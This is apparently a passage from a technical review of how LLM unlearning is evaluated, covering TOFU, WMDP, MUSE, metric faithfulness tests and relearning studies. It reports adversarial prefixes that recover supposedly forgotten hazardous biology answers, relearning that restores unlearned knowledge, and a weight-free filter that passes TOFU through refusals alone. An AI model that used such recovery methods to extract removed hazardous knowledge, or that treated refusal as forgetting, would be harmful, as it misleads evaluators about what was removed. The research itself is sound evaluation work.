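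TOFU compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retrained reference, rather than with 1, because the reference's own ratios may differ from 1. It computes the ratio for every forget question with each model and compares the two lists using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the threshold at which the share of values below it differs most between the two lists. The resulting p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. This p-value is called forget quality, and many papers report its base-10 logarithm, for which the best possible value is 0.

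Comparing whole distributions is safer than comparing averages, but the p-value also depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap between the two lists is 15 percentage points, the p-value is about 0.8 with the 40 questions of TOFU's smallest forget set, which looks like success, but about 0.0002 with the 400 questions of the largest. A high forget quality on the smallest set may therefore mean only that there were too few questions to detect a difference. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports that the result also changes considerably depending on whether one scores the paraphrase or the original wording of the answer.

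*TOFU* lists, as one property the test ought to have, that a model with random weights should also pass, since it has no information about the authors either. Forget quality therefore needs a second metric that detects general damage to the model. TOFU's model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The scores are word overlap, answer probability and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. One low score reduces the harmonic mean sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.45.

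### Exact memorisation and extraction strength

Exact memorisation and extraction strength both go through the true answer one token at a time. At each position the model sees the question and all the true tokens so far, and the evaluator checks whether its top choice for the next token is correct. Exact memorisation is the share of positions at which it is. Extraction strength is

$$1-\frac{k}{|y|},$$

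where $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $k$ is the smallest number of true tokens that someone must supply before the model completes the rest without a mistake. If the model always writes its top choice, it finishes correctly only when every remaining choice is right. So $k$ is simply the position of the last error.

Take the answer "Lena Orr lives in Oslo and works as a nurse", and count each of its ten words as one token.

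| Where the model's top choice is wrong | $k$ | Exact memorisation | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Position 1, where it starts "I don't know" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Position 5, where it prefers "Bergen" to "Oslo" | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Positions 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position 10, where it prefers "teacher" to "nurse" | 10 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The model that says "I don't know" would score zero for word overlap when asked directly, but given the single word "Lena" it produces the rest of the answer, so its extraction strength is 0.9. The last row shows a defect in extraction strength, since the model still puts Lena Orr in Oslo but gets the lowest possible score because its one mistake comes at the end. Averaging over hundreds of answers reduces this problem, but a low extraction strength does not establish that the model has lost every fact in an answer.

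### Membership inference

Someone whose medical record was in the training data may want the model not to recite it, and may also want nobody to be able to tell that it was there. Models usually predict their training text better than similar text they weren't trained on. A membership inference attack uses this difference to guess which passages were in the training data.

To score an unlearned model, researchers take passages from the forget set and comparable passages that were never in training. They then estimate the probability that a random forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. Call this probability $A$. If the two kinds of passage look alike, $A$ is 0.5. MUSE judges familiarity from the least probable tokens in each passage and compares the result with the retrained reference:

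$$\text{privacy score}=100\times\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A large negative score means the forget passages are still too familiar to the model. A large positive score means they have become much less familiar than ordinary unseen text, so they can still be identified. For example, if $A$ is 0.48 for the reference and 1.00 for the unlearned model, the score is +108. On MUSE's news articles, *GROM* (2026) reports scores above 100 for NPO and gradient difference, compared with −3.8 for its own method.

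These attacks give noisy results. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that the one MUSE uses can be sensitive to the choice of passages and that its results can vary a lot between random samples. This attack also needs unseen passages that closely resemble the forget set, which a developer facing a real deletion request may not have.

### Eight methods on TOFU

Dorna and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons on equal terms. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on TOFU and tested eight methods for removing 10 per cent of the authors, using 27 trials per method to find good settings. They paraphrased the test questions because TOFU's own evaluation reuses questions from training.

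The overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores, for forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorisation, the probability of a paraphrased answer and the truth ratio, all reversed so that higher means less knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles the retrained reference model under four membership inference attacks. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check that replies about the forgotten authors are not gibberish.

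| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL (lowers the true token's score) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO (trains on plausible false answers) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
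| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL ("I don't know", ordinary training) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO ("I don't know", preference training) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

In the forgetting column, the most extreme score is again not the best, because the retrained reference scores only 0.31. Gradient difference scores 0.97. It has pushed the answers far below the level expected from a model that never learned the material, and its privacy score is close to zero as a result. SimNPO scores almost the same as the reference.

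Leaving privacy out of the average nearly reverses the ranking. Gradient difference rises from last place to first, and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. The retrained reference, which unlearning methods try to reproduce, would come seventh out of nine, so the ranking doesn't measure closeness to that ideal. (Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for the reference in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.)

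Even the ranking that includes privacy gives a method credit for forgetting more than the reference does. With the reference's forgetting score of 0.31 and its other scores unchanged, RMU would have an overall score of 0.44, well below SimNPO's.

The tuning also affects the result. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer without a retrained reference could not compute the privacy score, but they included privacy in the final ranking. NPO's privacy score of 0.06 may therefore be due as much to settings chosen for strong forgetting as to NPO itself, and a gentler setting might have scored much better. They acknowledge that the choice of model during tuning can change the ranking a great deal. Their results support the claim that over-forgetting is common and easy to mistake for success, but are weaker evidence that SimNPO is the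 best method, particularly because they come from one small model.

### Where to stop

How much a model forgets depends on when unlearning stops, and most papers report results from only one stopping point. For example, one method might score 0.9 for forgetting and 0.6 for retention, while another scores 0.6 and 0.9. We can't tell which is better from these scores, because the first method might have matched the second on both if it had stopped sooner.

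Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, propose two remedies, which they use to test whether it helps to confine unlearning to particular neurons. Both start by blending the weights before unlearning, $\theta_0$, with the weights after it, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models, from untouched to fully unlearned. The first remedy is to find the point on this path where model utility has fallen to 95 per cent of its original value and report forget quality there, so that all methods are compared at the same loss of utility.

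The second remedy plots extraction strength on the retain set against one minus extraction strength on the forget set over the whole path, and measures the area under the curve. For example, two methods might both start with perfect retention and no forgetting, and both end with complete forgetting and a retention of 0.4. Halfway through the forgetting, one still has a retention of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.80 and 0.65, even though the two methods have the same endpoints.

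The area and forget quality can rank methods differently. In OLMo2-7B, with updates to a random tenth of the value vectors, NPO had the largest area of four methods, at 0.64, and RMU the smallest, at 0.44. At 95 per cent utility, RMU had the highest forget quality, at −13.0 on the logarithmic scale, and NPO the lowest, at −14.2, though random variation between runs could explain much of that gap. The rankings can differ because the area measures how much a model forgets, while forget quality measures how closely it resembles the retrained reference model. Even the best average forget quality in these experiments was about −8.6, a p-value of roughly three in a billion, so the unlearned models remained easy to tell from the retrained one.

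Blended models, made by linearly interpolating between two sets of weights, are also used for convenience. A model halfway between the two may not behave like one whose training stopped halfway.

One can also fix the amount of forgetting and compare how much general ability the model loses. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) does this on WMDP by bringing accuracy to 39 to 40 per cent with each method. The paper's own method then lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for a method that works on internal states and 10.6 for gradient ascent. But 40 per cent is well above guessing, and the order could change if the methods had to lower WMDP accuracy further.

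### Damage that general tests miss

All these comparisons assume that the utility score reflects the damage unlearning does. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They excluded any question that the forget set would help to answer, and had another language model grade the replies from 1 to 10.

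To find questions about nearby knowledge, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For more distant knowledge, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly.

After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a standard test, fell only slightly, from 58.5 to 57.4 per cent. But its average grade on 105 questions close to the unlearned material fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7 per cent of its replies to those questions received the lowest grade. The unlearned model could not give a coherent answer to a general question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. On 75 questions found by the reinforcement-learning search, 98.7 per cent of replies received the lowest grade.

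The last figure was guaranteed to be near 100 per cent, because the search kept only questions on which the unlearned model had failed. It proves that such questions exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The 45.7 per cent figure is more informative, since nobody selected the nearby questions for failure. Some of that loss may still have been legitimate, because the researchers checked for overlap against only 200 documents sampled from the forget corpus.

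Three gradient-based methods, tested on a different forget set, received the lowest grade on 31.7 to 75.2 per cent of nearby questions. Their scores rose on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, probably because it was also their retain set.

The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned one unlearned model on the questions it had failed. Its grade on nearby questions recovered from 3.5 to 7.5, but a tenth of its replies to the forget prompts became harmful again, and a new search found more holes. A second version, which pulled the model's predictions towards those of the original model, left fewer holes but made 90 per cent of the replies to the forget prompts harmful. The researchers also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start, but after each of three rounds the search found new questions on which the model failed.

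In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a fixed test. They extended WMDP by having GPT-5.2 write 100 "boundary" questions each for biology and cybersecurity, on safe topics close to the hazardous ones.

| Accuracy, per cent | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, related subjects | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology, before | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
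| Zephyr-7B, biology, after RMU | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity, before | 60.1 | 55.5 | 97 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity, after ELM | 53.9 | 51.5 | 38 |

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains a model to avoid words that would suggest expertise in the target subject. Few MMLU questions are closely related to the forget set, so even a collapse in accuracy on those questions barely changes the average score. Restricting MMLU to related subjects does not help much.

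A fall of 51 points on 100 questions is far too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear what the questions measure. GPT-5.2 was prompted to write them at doctoral level, yet Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly and only 75 per cent of those on school and college biology. Either the new questions are easier than intended, or the wording of the options gives the answer away. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

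A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. When Diamant and colleagues put a few boundary questions with their answers before each new question, the biology accuracy of the Zephyr model unlearned with ELM rose from 28 to 93 per cent. With the other four unlearning methods, accuracy fell to 25 per cent, the level of guessing.

### Questions that mix the two sets

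The benchmarks ask forget and retain questions separately, although real users mix them. Thaker and colleagues combined a TOFU question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in a single prompt. A retrained model invents an answer to the first and gets the second right. A model trained to refuse tended to refuse the whole prompt, although it answered the retained question well when it came alone. Gradient ascent's score barely changed, but it was lower to begin with. A method's ranking can therefore depend on whether the questions are asked separately or together.

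Their change to WMDP was smaller still. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget documents, and removed questions where it might have been a reasonable answer. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, since the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy fell by nearly 30 per cent on college biology and by 28 per cent across all subjects. A single conspicuous term can apparently trigger the scrambled internal state that RMU trains into the model.

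Thaker's group also showed that a program can pass TOFU without unlearning anything. Without changing the model's weights, their program searched each question and answer for the full name of an author to be forgotten and, if it found one, replaced the answer with an apology. It blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7 per cent of those in the largest, and left every retained answer intact.

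The example is slightly unfair to TOFU, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge in a note, because TOFU's forget quality measures resemblance to a retrained model, and a fixed apology does not resemble that model's answers. But the example is a fair objection to the many papers that count refusals or low word overlap as forgetting. Adversarial prompts also cast doubt on these measures, since they often recover answers that the model no longer gives to a direct question.

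An unlearning method can fit a test such as WMDP by accident. One approach trained a classifier to recognise hazardous questions and corrupted only those prompts. The classifier had learned to detect the word "college", which the testing software put in an introductory line before many harmless questions. Without that line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 per cent, worse than random guessing.

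Thaker and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of this type are "limited measures of progress in the best case". They recommend hidden test questions in unfamiliar formats, a precisely specified forget set, and a statement of what an attacker can do. *The WMDP Benchmark* had already warned that relying on its benchmark alone could create a false sense of safety.

Dorna and colleagues, three of whom had worked on TOFU, accept the criticism and agree that the separation of forget and retain questions needs more scrutiny. They address part of the criticism by paraphrasing questions and adding privacy tests, but each question in their comparison is still about only one author.

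## Tests of the metrics on models whose knowledge is known

A model can score low on these metrics and still output the answer it was meant to forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU in which a model had to forget the language one author writes in. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the true answer from 0.98 to 0.06, the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20 and the truth ratio from 0.63 to 0.34. The new output was a jumble that kept repeating "always", but it still contained the correct word, "English".

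One example isn't enough to estimate how often a metric goes wrong. For that, researchers need to test the metric on models whose knowledge they know in advance, much as doctors check a new diagnostic test on patients whose condition they already know.

### Models trained with and without the facts

Dorna and colleagues trained 60 such models, all starting from a Llama model with one billion weights. Half learned the facts about the 20 authors in TOFU's largest forget set and half did not. Both halves learned about the other 180 authors, and each half used three versions of the remaining data:

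- With the facts: the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers, or biographies written from the answers.
- Without the facts: nothing further, wrong answers to the same questions, or biographies of random celebrities.

Varying the learning rate (five values) and the stopping point (five or ten passes through the data) brings each half to 30 models. The variety prevents a metric from succeeding by detecting something other than the facts. For example, if only the informed models had seen the forget questions, a metric could separate the two halves by detecting familiarity with the questions. The models trained on wrong answers rule that out because they have seen the questions too.

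Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to the informed models. They measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen informed model scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformed one. A metric that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. They found an AUC of 0.92 for extraction strength, which means it ordered about 828 of the 900 possible pairs correctly. Word overlap had an AUC of 0.79, or about 711 pairs.

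The truth ratio had the highest AUC, 0.95, but its lead over extraction strength may be due to chance. The 30 models in each half come from only 15 training runs, with two stopping points per run. Even if all 30 were independent, an AUC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04.

A more basic limit is that none of these 60 models has unlearned anything. They either learned the facts normally or never saw them. A model trained to hide a fact belongs to neither group, so even a metric that separates the two groups perfectly could give it the same score as a model that never learned the fact.

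### Whether a "forgotten" result survives compression and relearning

To cover that case, the same researchers took about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods and disturbed them in two ways. They either compressed the weights to four bits each, which adds no information about the forgotten authors, or trained the model on the forget set for one more pass. If the content comes back too easily, the earlier low score was misleading.

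Let $m$ be a metric's score, with higher values meaning more knowledge. The robustness scores for compression, $Q$, and relearning, $R$, are

$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{after}}},\,1\right),\qquad
R=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{retrained}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{retrained}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{before}}},\,1\right).$$

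(The paper labels the two scores in $Q$ the other way round, which would reward a rise after compression, but its description fits only this order.)

If compression raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, $Q$ is 0.5. Relearning is measured against a retrained reference, because any model will learn something from the forget set. If the reference goes from 0.10 to 0.30 and the unlearned model from 0.10 to 0.50, $R$ is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. The unlearned model gained twice as much from the same training, which suggests that it still held part of the knowledge when its score was 0.10.

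A metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust and completely useless. The overall score therefore combines robustness with faithfulness, $F$, using two harmonic means:

$$B=\frac{2QR}{Q+R},\qquad \text{overall}=\frac{2FB}{F+B}.$$

| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
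| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

For extraction strength, $B$ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.68 / 1.63, or 0.79, and the overall score is 2 × 0.92 × 0.79 / 1.71, or 0.85. Replacing the harmonic means with ordinary averages leaves the top three metrics in the same order, with extraction strength first. An earlier comparison of four metrics, which Dorna and colleagues cite, also favoured extraction strength.

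Membership inference detects exposure to the facts very well in models that nobody has tampered with. But its compression score is 0.48, which means that the knowledge score roughly doubles when the weights are rounded. A privacy test passed before compression may therefore provide little information about the compressed model that a company deploys.

The probability of a paraphrased answer has the lowest faithfulness of the 12 metrics tested and ranks joint third only because of its relearning score. Dorna's comparison of unlearning methods includes this metric in its forgetting score, which is a reason to treat small differences in that comparison with caution.

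### What the robustness scores depend on

A metric's measured robustness depends on which unlearned models it is tested on. Dorna and colleagues left out every model that had lost more than 20 per cent of its utility. For each metric, they also left out models that still scored above its threshold for knowing the facts, since those would not have passed as unlearned. Each metric was therefore tested on a different group of models. For the compression test, they used only models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, where compression has the most effect.

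A metric's average $R$ also depends on the mix of unlearning methods tested. Suppose a metric gives low scores to models from two methods. Models from the first relearn no faster than the reference, so their $R$ is 1, while models from the second relearn quickly and have an $R$ of 0.4. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.70. If nine in ten models come from the second method, the average falls to 0.46, although the metric hasn't changed. A new unlearning method whose models score low on extraction strength but keep the knowledge could lower that metric's average in the same way.

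*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) raises another objection. Both formulas penalise a metric only when its score rises, so they miss falls that occur because compression or further training has damaged the model's ability to write. The paper repeats the experiment on the same Llama model, using 60 models whose training is known, 150 unlearned models and 20 metrics. Its own score, which uses activation patching (copying internal states from one run into another to see what they carry), ranks first for faithfulness, robustness and overall. This result is encouraging for methods that look inside the model, but the people who proposed the score also ran the comparison.

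### The same test on a model that reads images

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure in October 2026 to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The study used MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of profiles of people, and trained models on three datasets with the target facts and three without, at five learning rates. Of 13 metrics, BLEU had the highest overall score, 0.95, and word overlap came second. BLEU counts how many of the short word sequences in a model's answer also occur in the true answer. The two studies don't show whether BLEU is better than extraction strength, which came first in Dorna and colleagues' study, because neither tested both metrics.

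The metrics that both studies tested are more informative.

| Metric | Faithfulness, text model | Faithfulness, image model | Overall, text model | Overall, image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

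The two most faithful of these metrics on the text model are the two least faithful on the image model. Both studies compute faithfulness the same way, so a difference in formulas can't explain the reversal.

The overall scores are harder to compare, because Chen and colleagues compute the compression ratio from a forgetting score instead of a knowledge score. Suppose compression doubles a knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.10. Dorna's formula gives 0.05/0.10, or 0.50, which counts as a serious failure. If the forgetting score is one minus the knowledge score, it falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and Chen's formula gives 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the same change barely shows.

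The image model may also have learned too little to test forgetting. On the forget set, the model trained on all the profiles filled in 13.5 per cent of the blanks correctly, against 12.5 per cent for the retrained reference. On multiple-choice questions, they scored 38.8 and 36.7 per cent. Training had a clearer effect on the probability of the true answers, which was 0.50 in the first model and 0.25 in the reference. Accuracy on blanks and on multiple-choice questions had low faithfulness in this study (0.63 and 0.60), but that may only be because the model's answers hardly reflected the facts it was trained on. Relearning also had little to restore, which may be why nine of the 13 metrics had relearning scores above 0.7.

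Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, propose checking for this before any unlearning begins. Under their training recipe, MLLMU-Bench failed the check because its memorisation gap was 0.13, below the required 0.15. The threshold is arbitrary and the failure narrow, but it is consistent with the small differences in Chen's results. Another benchmark they examined, MMBench, had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 distinct questions, so a random split also put about half of the forget questions in the retain set.

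They then produced 234 unlearned models to test metrics on, since the pools of informed and uninformed models contained none. They measured how far each model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets was from that of a retrained reference. A metric that measures successful unlearning should track this distance, but membership inference did not (correlation −0.14, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.33 to 0.06). Lower accuracy on the forget set generally went with a smaller distance, but only among models that still answered at least 70 per cent of the retain questions correctly. Among the more damaged models, ranking the unlearning methods by forget-set accuracy gave the opposite order.

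Of the 170 models above that 70 per cent line, 132 had accuracies closer to those of the retrained reference model than the original model's were. But 159 of the 170 had internal activations further from the reference's than the original model's were. Matching two accuracy figures is therefore a weak test of equivalence, although the distance between activations doesn't show that the facts are still in the model.

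A metric's ranking on one model and dataset is not enough to justify using that metric on another. A developer would need to confirm that the model had learned the material, then repeat the test in the new setting.

### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that relearning tests, which are meant to expose hidden knowledge, may themselves teach the model that knowledge. If so, a model that had truly forgotten something would look as if it still knew it.

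Their clearest experiment uses Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known about TOFU's invented authors. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose substantially, although they were about different people. The two sets must share something other than facts, such as patterns in how the right answers were written. A rise in forget-set accuracy after training on retain data is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge was still in the model.

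This objection applies less to Dorna's relearning score, which divides the gain of a retrained reference by the gain of the unlearned model, because the reference would benefit from the same regularities. Raw accuracy after relearning doesn't correct for them, and WMDP has no retrained reference with which to do so.

Feng and colleagues extend the argument to adversarial prompts, in which a program searches for a string of tokens that, placed before a question, makes the model answer it. One such attack used 100 tokens and brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four answers takes two bits, so the answers to 55 per cent of 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits, which the prompt could in principle hold.

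This calculation proves less than it seems to, because the search for the prompt used fewer than ten questions and had no access to the answers to the others. The prompt therefore couldn't encode those answers, and any of them that it elicited came from the model.

In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had overfitted to them, then used that model and seven of the questions to search for a prefix. When they put the prefix before the questions they gave to the original Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They interpret this as the prompt injecting knowledge. The experiment shows that a prompt can raise the score of a model that has not unlearned anything. It does not show how much of the rise came from new information, because the original model may have known more than its first score showed,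 in which case the prefix only helped it to answer.

Their evidence that the format of the answer matters is stronger. With an adversarial prefix, accuracy was 53.9 per cent when they took the most probable letter among A, B, C and D as the model's answer, and 26.3 per cent when the model had to write the answer out. The format also changed the comparison between unlearning methods. For Zephyr-7B, they searched for the shortest added text that would produce the correct answer, and counted a success if the text was short enough.

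| How the model had to answer | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable of the four letters | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| Correct letter more probable than any other token | Far fewer successes | Far fewer successes |
| Answer written out in full | Fewer successes on biology and cybersecurity | More successes than before unlearning |

NPO had worked by the second measure, but by the third it had made the answers easier to extract. The researchers conclude that tests should add as little information as possible and match how people will use the model. They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget" and report results for several formats side by side. They also recommend tests for memorised text as one-sided evidence: unlearning has failed if a short prompt still retrieves a training passage, but it has not necessarily succeeded if none does.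 Their experiments cover only a few methods, which is enough to show that the flaws exist but not how often they overturn published results.

The choice of test sentences has a similar effect. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) compared seven metrics on forget sets and on very differently worded sentences that followed from them in meaning. The scores depended heavily on how close the wording was to the forget set, and the paper concludes that the metrics overfit. It is equally possible that the metrics were right and the unlearning had reached only the original wording. Either way, a score from the forget set alone overstates what the model has lost.

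### Paired models at the scale of pretraining

Most of the models in these experiments learned their target facts through fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. Real deletion requests often concern text from pretraining, the much longer first stage, which is too expensive to repeat 60 times. As a partial substitute, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, pretrained pairs of models with one or eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary text and the other on the same text with book passages, invented biographies and test questions inserted. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

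Because the assignment was random, items that appeared zero times are a fair comparison for the rest. A loss-based membership inference attack on the largest model separated inserted biographies from unseen ones with the following AUCs.

| Times the biography appeared | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same attack had a faithfulness of 0.93 in Dorna's experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one concerns texts within a single model and the other compares models. But the models in Dorna's pool saw the target facts five or ten times at the end of training, which makes the facts unusually easy to detect. Wei and colleagues found that text inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining left no measurable memory by the end, while text inserted in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout.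 For a document that appeared once in pretraining, membership inference would do little better than chance, so a good privacy score after unlearning would be almost no evidence that the unlearning had worked.

Metrics also differ in how many times a passage must appear in the training data before they detect it. For Wikipedia passages in the eight-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss showed a difference after four appearances, while a test of whether the model could continue the passage word for word showed none until 16 appearances.

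The pairs also provide a reference for unlearning. Wei's group took items that had appeared 256 times, tried to remove half of them from the largest model and checked whether it kept the other half. A perfect method would make the model match the one without insertions on the items to be removed and leave it unchanged on the rest. They tried RMU and two other methods with many settings, and none achieved this. All three moved the model towards the reference on the items to be removed but also damaged its performance on those it should have kept.

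This reference is not strictly a retrained model, because the model without insertions lacks every inserted item, including the half that should stay. The target therefore has to combine that model's scores on the half to be forgotten with the other model's scores on the half that should stay. This is reasonable only if the inserted items hardly affect one another. To check this, the researchers trained three smaller models with one kind of insertion each, and these behaved much like the model with all of them. The project also has only one pair for each combination of model size and training length, so a comparison can't separate the effect of the inserted text from random variation between training runs. The whole project took about 200,000 hours of GPU time, so most research groups could not train a pool of 30 such pairs.

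## What returns after further training or compression

Dorna and colleagues used relearning and compression to evaluate unlearning metrics, and these procedures also measure what an unlearned model retains. A relearning test needs the retrained reference model as a control, as in their study. The test must train both models on the same text, with the same learning rate and number of steps, because each of these affects how much a model learns.

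What recovery can prove depends on the relearning text.

| Relearning text | Possible sources of recovery | Role of the control |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | Residue in the weights, or the text itself | Essential, since the text contains the answers |
| Related text without the answers | Residue, or clues and patterns in the text | Shows how far the clues alone would lead |
| Unrelated text | Residue, or repair of a damaged ability to answer | Shows how much practice in answering helps |

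### Training on the forget set

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, forget scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. They then trained it briefly on all of that material. With gradient ascent, the outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy: before, unlearned, relearned | Retain-set accuracy: before, unlearned, relearned |
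|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9, 16.8, 80.8 | 65.5, 14.4, 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9, 9.1, 80.0 | 65.5, 6.2, 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9, 0.0, 2.1 | 65.5, 0.0, 1.8 |

At the two lower rates, the model looked ruined and then recovered completely. Its forget-set accuracy ended above its starting level, so the extra training must have taught it something new as well as uncovering what it had retained. Xu's group did not give the same training to a model that had never seen the forget set, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed to the recovery. The retain-set results are better evidence that something survived unlearning. Accuracy there rose by about 50 points or more although the relearning text contained none of the retain examples, which suggests that unlearning had blocked a general ability to handle such text without destroying it.

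At the highest rate almost nothing came back, but the model had also lost everything it was supposed to keep. In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues never found forgetting that was both permanent and confined to the forget set, and further training on a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance.

### Training on related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models again on text that left out the answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, unlearned it, and then trained it on passages that never contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model went back to naming Hermione Granger. They ran the same test with the title of an invented author's book in TOFU. After light unlearning, more than 70 per cent of recovery attempts succeeded on both datasets, and heavier unlearning made recovery harder. They also checked that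 the relearning text was not enough to work out the missing names.

Hu's group also tested relearning on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with less conclusive results. They trained unlearned copies of Zephyr-7B on general, publicly available information related to 15 of the WMDP questions, and had a language model grade the answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average grade was 5.9 for the original model, 1.0 after unlearning with NPO, and 5.1 after relearning. But the grade depends on how relevant an answer is, and the unlearned models often wrote garbled text, so part of the rise may be restored fluency. WMDP has no reference model retrained without the hazardous data, which could settle this. When the model had been unlearned with RMU, the group could easily restore its multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

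Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their test to address the concern that the text used for relearning might itself reveal the answers. Under their strict definition of removal, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different if the answer to a question had been different. For example, the weights should not depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

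To test this, they made Llama 3 8B forget a set of facts that have little to do with one another, such as the years of historical events. They then trained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Knowing the year of one event is little help in guessing the year of another, so a rise on the second group should come from the weights. Their score compares the unlearned model with the original model after the same extra training:

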